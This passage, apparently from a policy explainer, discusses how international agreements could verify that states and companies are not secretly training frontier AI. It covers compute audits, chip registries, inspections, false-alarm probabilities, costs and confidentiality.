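The accounts set a rough limit on what could stay hidden. If a company spends $10 billion a year on compute and the auditor could overlook 1% of it, the overlooked $100 million would rent about 5,700 H100s for a year at $2 per chip-hour. At 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision, those chips could perform about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in that year. An auditor who matched individual payments with suppliers' records could lower that limit.

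This package does not cover compute that never appears in the company's accounts, such as chips that a founder buys through another firm or that a government provides. It also covers only the audited company. An audit of an American company might reassure its American competitors, but China would still want to know what the US government was doing.

### What one state can offer alone

A government can require this kind of audit from every large developer in the country and punish false declarations. It can order cloud companies to report large rentals, check chip imports against a national registry, and give foreign inspectors electricity data and permission to visit. It can also promise not to interfere with other countries' satellites.

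Scher suggests that leaders should publicly declare secret AI development a serious offence even when a superior orders it. He cites a 1973 directive in which the CIA's director told all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal role. A government could back such a statement with legal protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it.

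These measures could make undeclared training by private companies quite unlikely. They do much less to rule out a project run by the government, which could falsify the electricity data, exclude military sites or withdraw the invitation if inspectors were close to finding the project. The government also cannot make foreign cloud companies or chipmakers open their records.

A rival may still learn something from the offer. Suppose an honest government would offer this access 60% of the time, but one with a covert project would do so only 20% of the time. On these invented figures, the offer would lower the rival's estimate of the chance of a covert project from 10% to about 4%. This depends on the access being risky for a government that is cheating. If inspectors can visit only places the government has chosen, a cheating government might make the same offer just as readily, and the rival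 would learn nothing from it.

### What needs a mutual agreement

Governments are unlikely to open chip factories and military sites to a rival that keeps its own closed. The most useful measures against a covert state project therefore have to be mutual:

- a chip registry that begins at the factory, with inspectors at the plants that make processors and memory and package them together;
- customer reports from cloud companies in every country that hosts large clusters;
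- private interviews with researchers, officials and suppliers' staff;
- challenge inspections at short notice, including at military sites, with managed access to protect unrelated secrets.

Scher and colleagues also propose that the United States and China each run their own verification effort, so that neither would have to trust an international body completely. Their draft borrows language from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's national technical means.

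This package covers all three routes to undeclared compute. A project that avoids the registry by using old chips still needs a site and staff, and one that rents chips abroad has to deceive a cloud company that reports its customers. The largest remaining gaps are chips sold before the registry began, small projects with few staff, and places where a government delays or refuses access. Inspectors also can't recover a model that someone stole before the agreement.

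*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives one co-author's estimate that a mutual agreement between the US and China would still leave a 20% chance of a covert project overtaking the deal or coming close enough to force the other side to react. The co-author thinks an American project could probably divert about as much compute as a Chinese one, but considers a breakdown of the deal the bigger danger. Measures that keep both countries in the agreement may therefore matter more than slightly better detection.

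Baker and colleagues do not expect any system to prevent violations indefinitely, because better chips and algorithms keep making violations easier. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced AI while governments prepare defences against capabilities that will eventually spread.

### Cost and false alarms

Verification would be expensive compared with past arms control, but not compared with what the AI industry spends. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. That money would mostly pay for checks on declared clusters. Searching for undeclared ones depends more on people than on equipment. Parshall calculates 6,700 inspections a year for a 10^26 FLOP run, which would cost $134 million at an assumed $20,000 each. The disruption to inspected businesses may be a bigger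 obstacle than the price.

False alarms are harder to deal with. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a covert project, and a method detects 80% of projects but also raises a false alarm in 5% of honest cases. If the method raises an alarm, the probability that a covert project exists is only about 25%, which justifies an investigation but not a punishment. If a second method with the same error rates, but different causes of error, also raises an alarm, the probability rises to about 84%.

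Adding methods also produces more false alarms. With five independent methods, each raising a false alarm in 5% of honest cases, an honest country would face at least one false alarm 23% of the time. If other governments treated every alarm as proof, honest countries would have less reason to stay in the agreement, and the gap between the expected penalties for cheating and complying would shrink.

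Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors respond to a suspected violation by first asking for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts like those in earlier arms-control treaties. Inspectors could then examine the suspicious site or organisation more closely, demand more intrusive checks and, in an extreme case, ask the country to switch off some or all of its declared clusters while they investigate. A partial penalty could deter a country from committing many small, ambiguous violations. Switching off declared clusters would not stop a hidden one, so inspectors who suspect undeclared compute need to be able to visit the site quickly.

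### Secrets on both sides

A country may fear that inspectors will steal its technology or learn where to attack. But completeness checks mainly concern how many chips exist and where they are, information that Baker and colleagues consider much less sensitive than model weights or training code. A list of data centres could still help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same danger.

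Tools for gathering information from human sources could also help a government control its own people. Scher warns that some measures could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. To reduce this risk, an agreement could limit interviews to fixed questions about undeclared training and require an international judge to approve searches. Whistleblower programmes carry less risk of abuse because people choose to take part.

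Intelligence agencies often cannot explain how they know something without exposing a source. They can instead tell inspectors where to look, and the inspectors can collect evidence that everyone can examine. The choice of location may still reveal that someone talked, especially if inspections are rare, so inspectors could hide these visits among random ones. If only two of 20 visits a year come from secret leads, the host has little reason to conclude from any single visit that it has an informant.

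Countries without large intelligence services would still have to rely on others to find violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country might trust the United States to look for Chinese violations, and China to look for American ones, because each has an interest in finding them. This interest could also lead either government to exaggerate weak evidence, so third countries would need inspectors who can check accusations on site.
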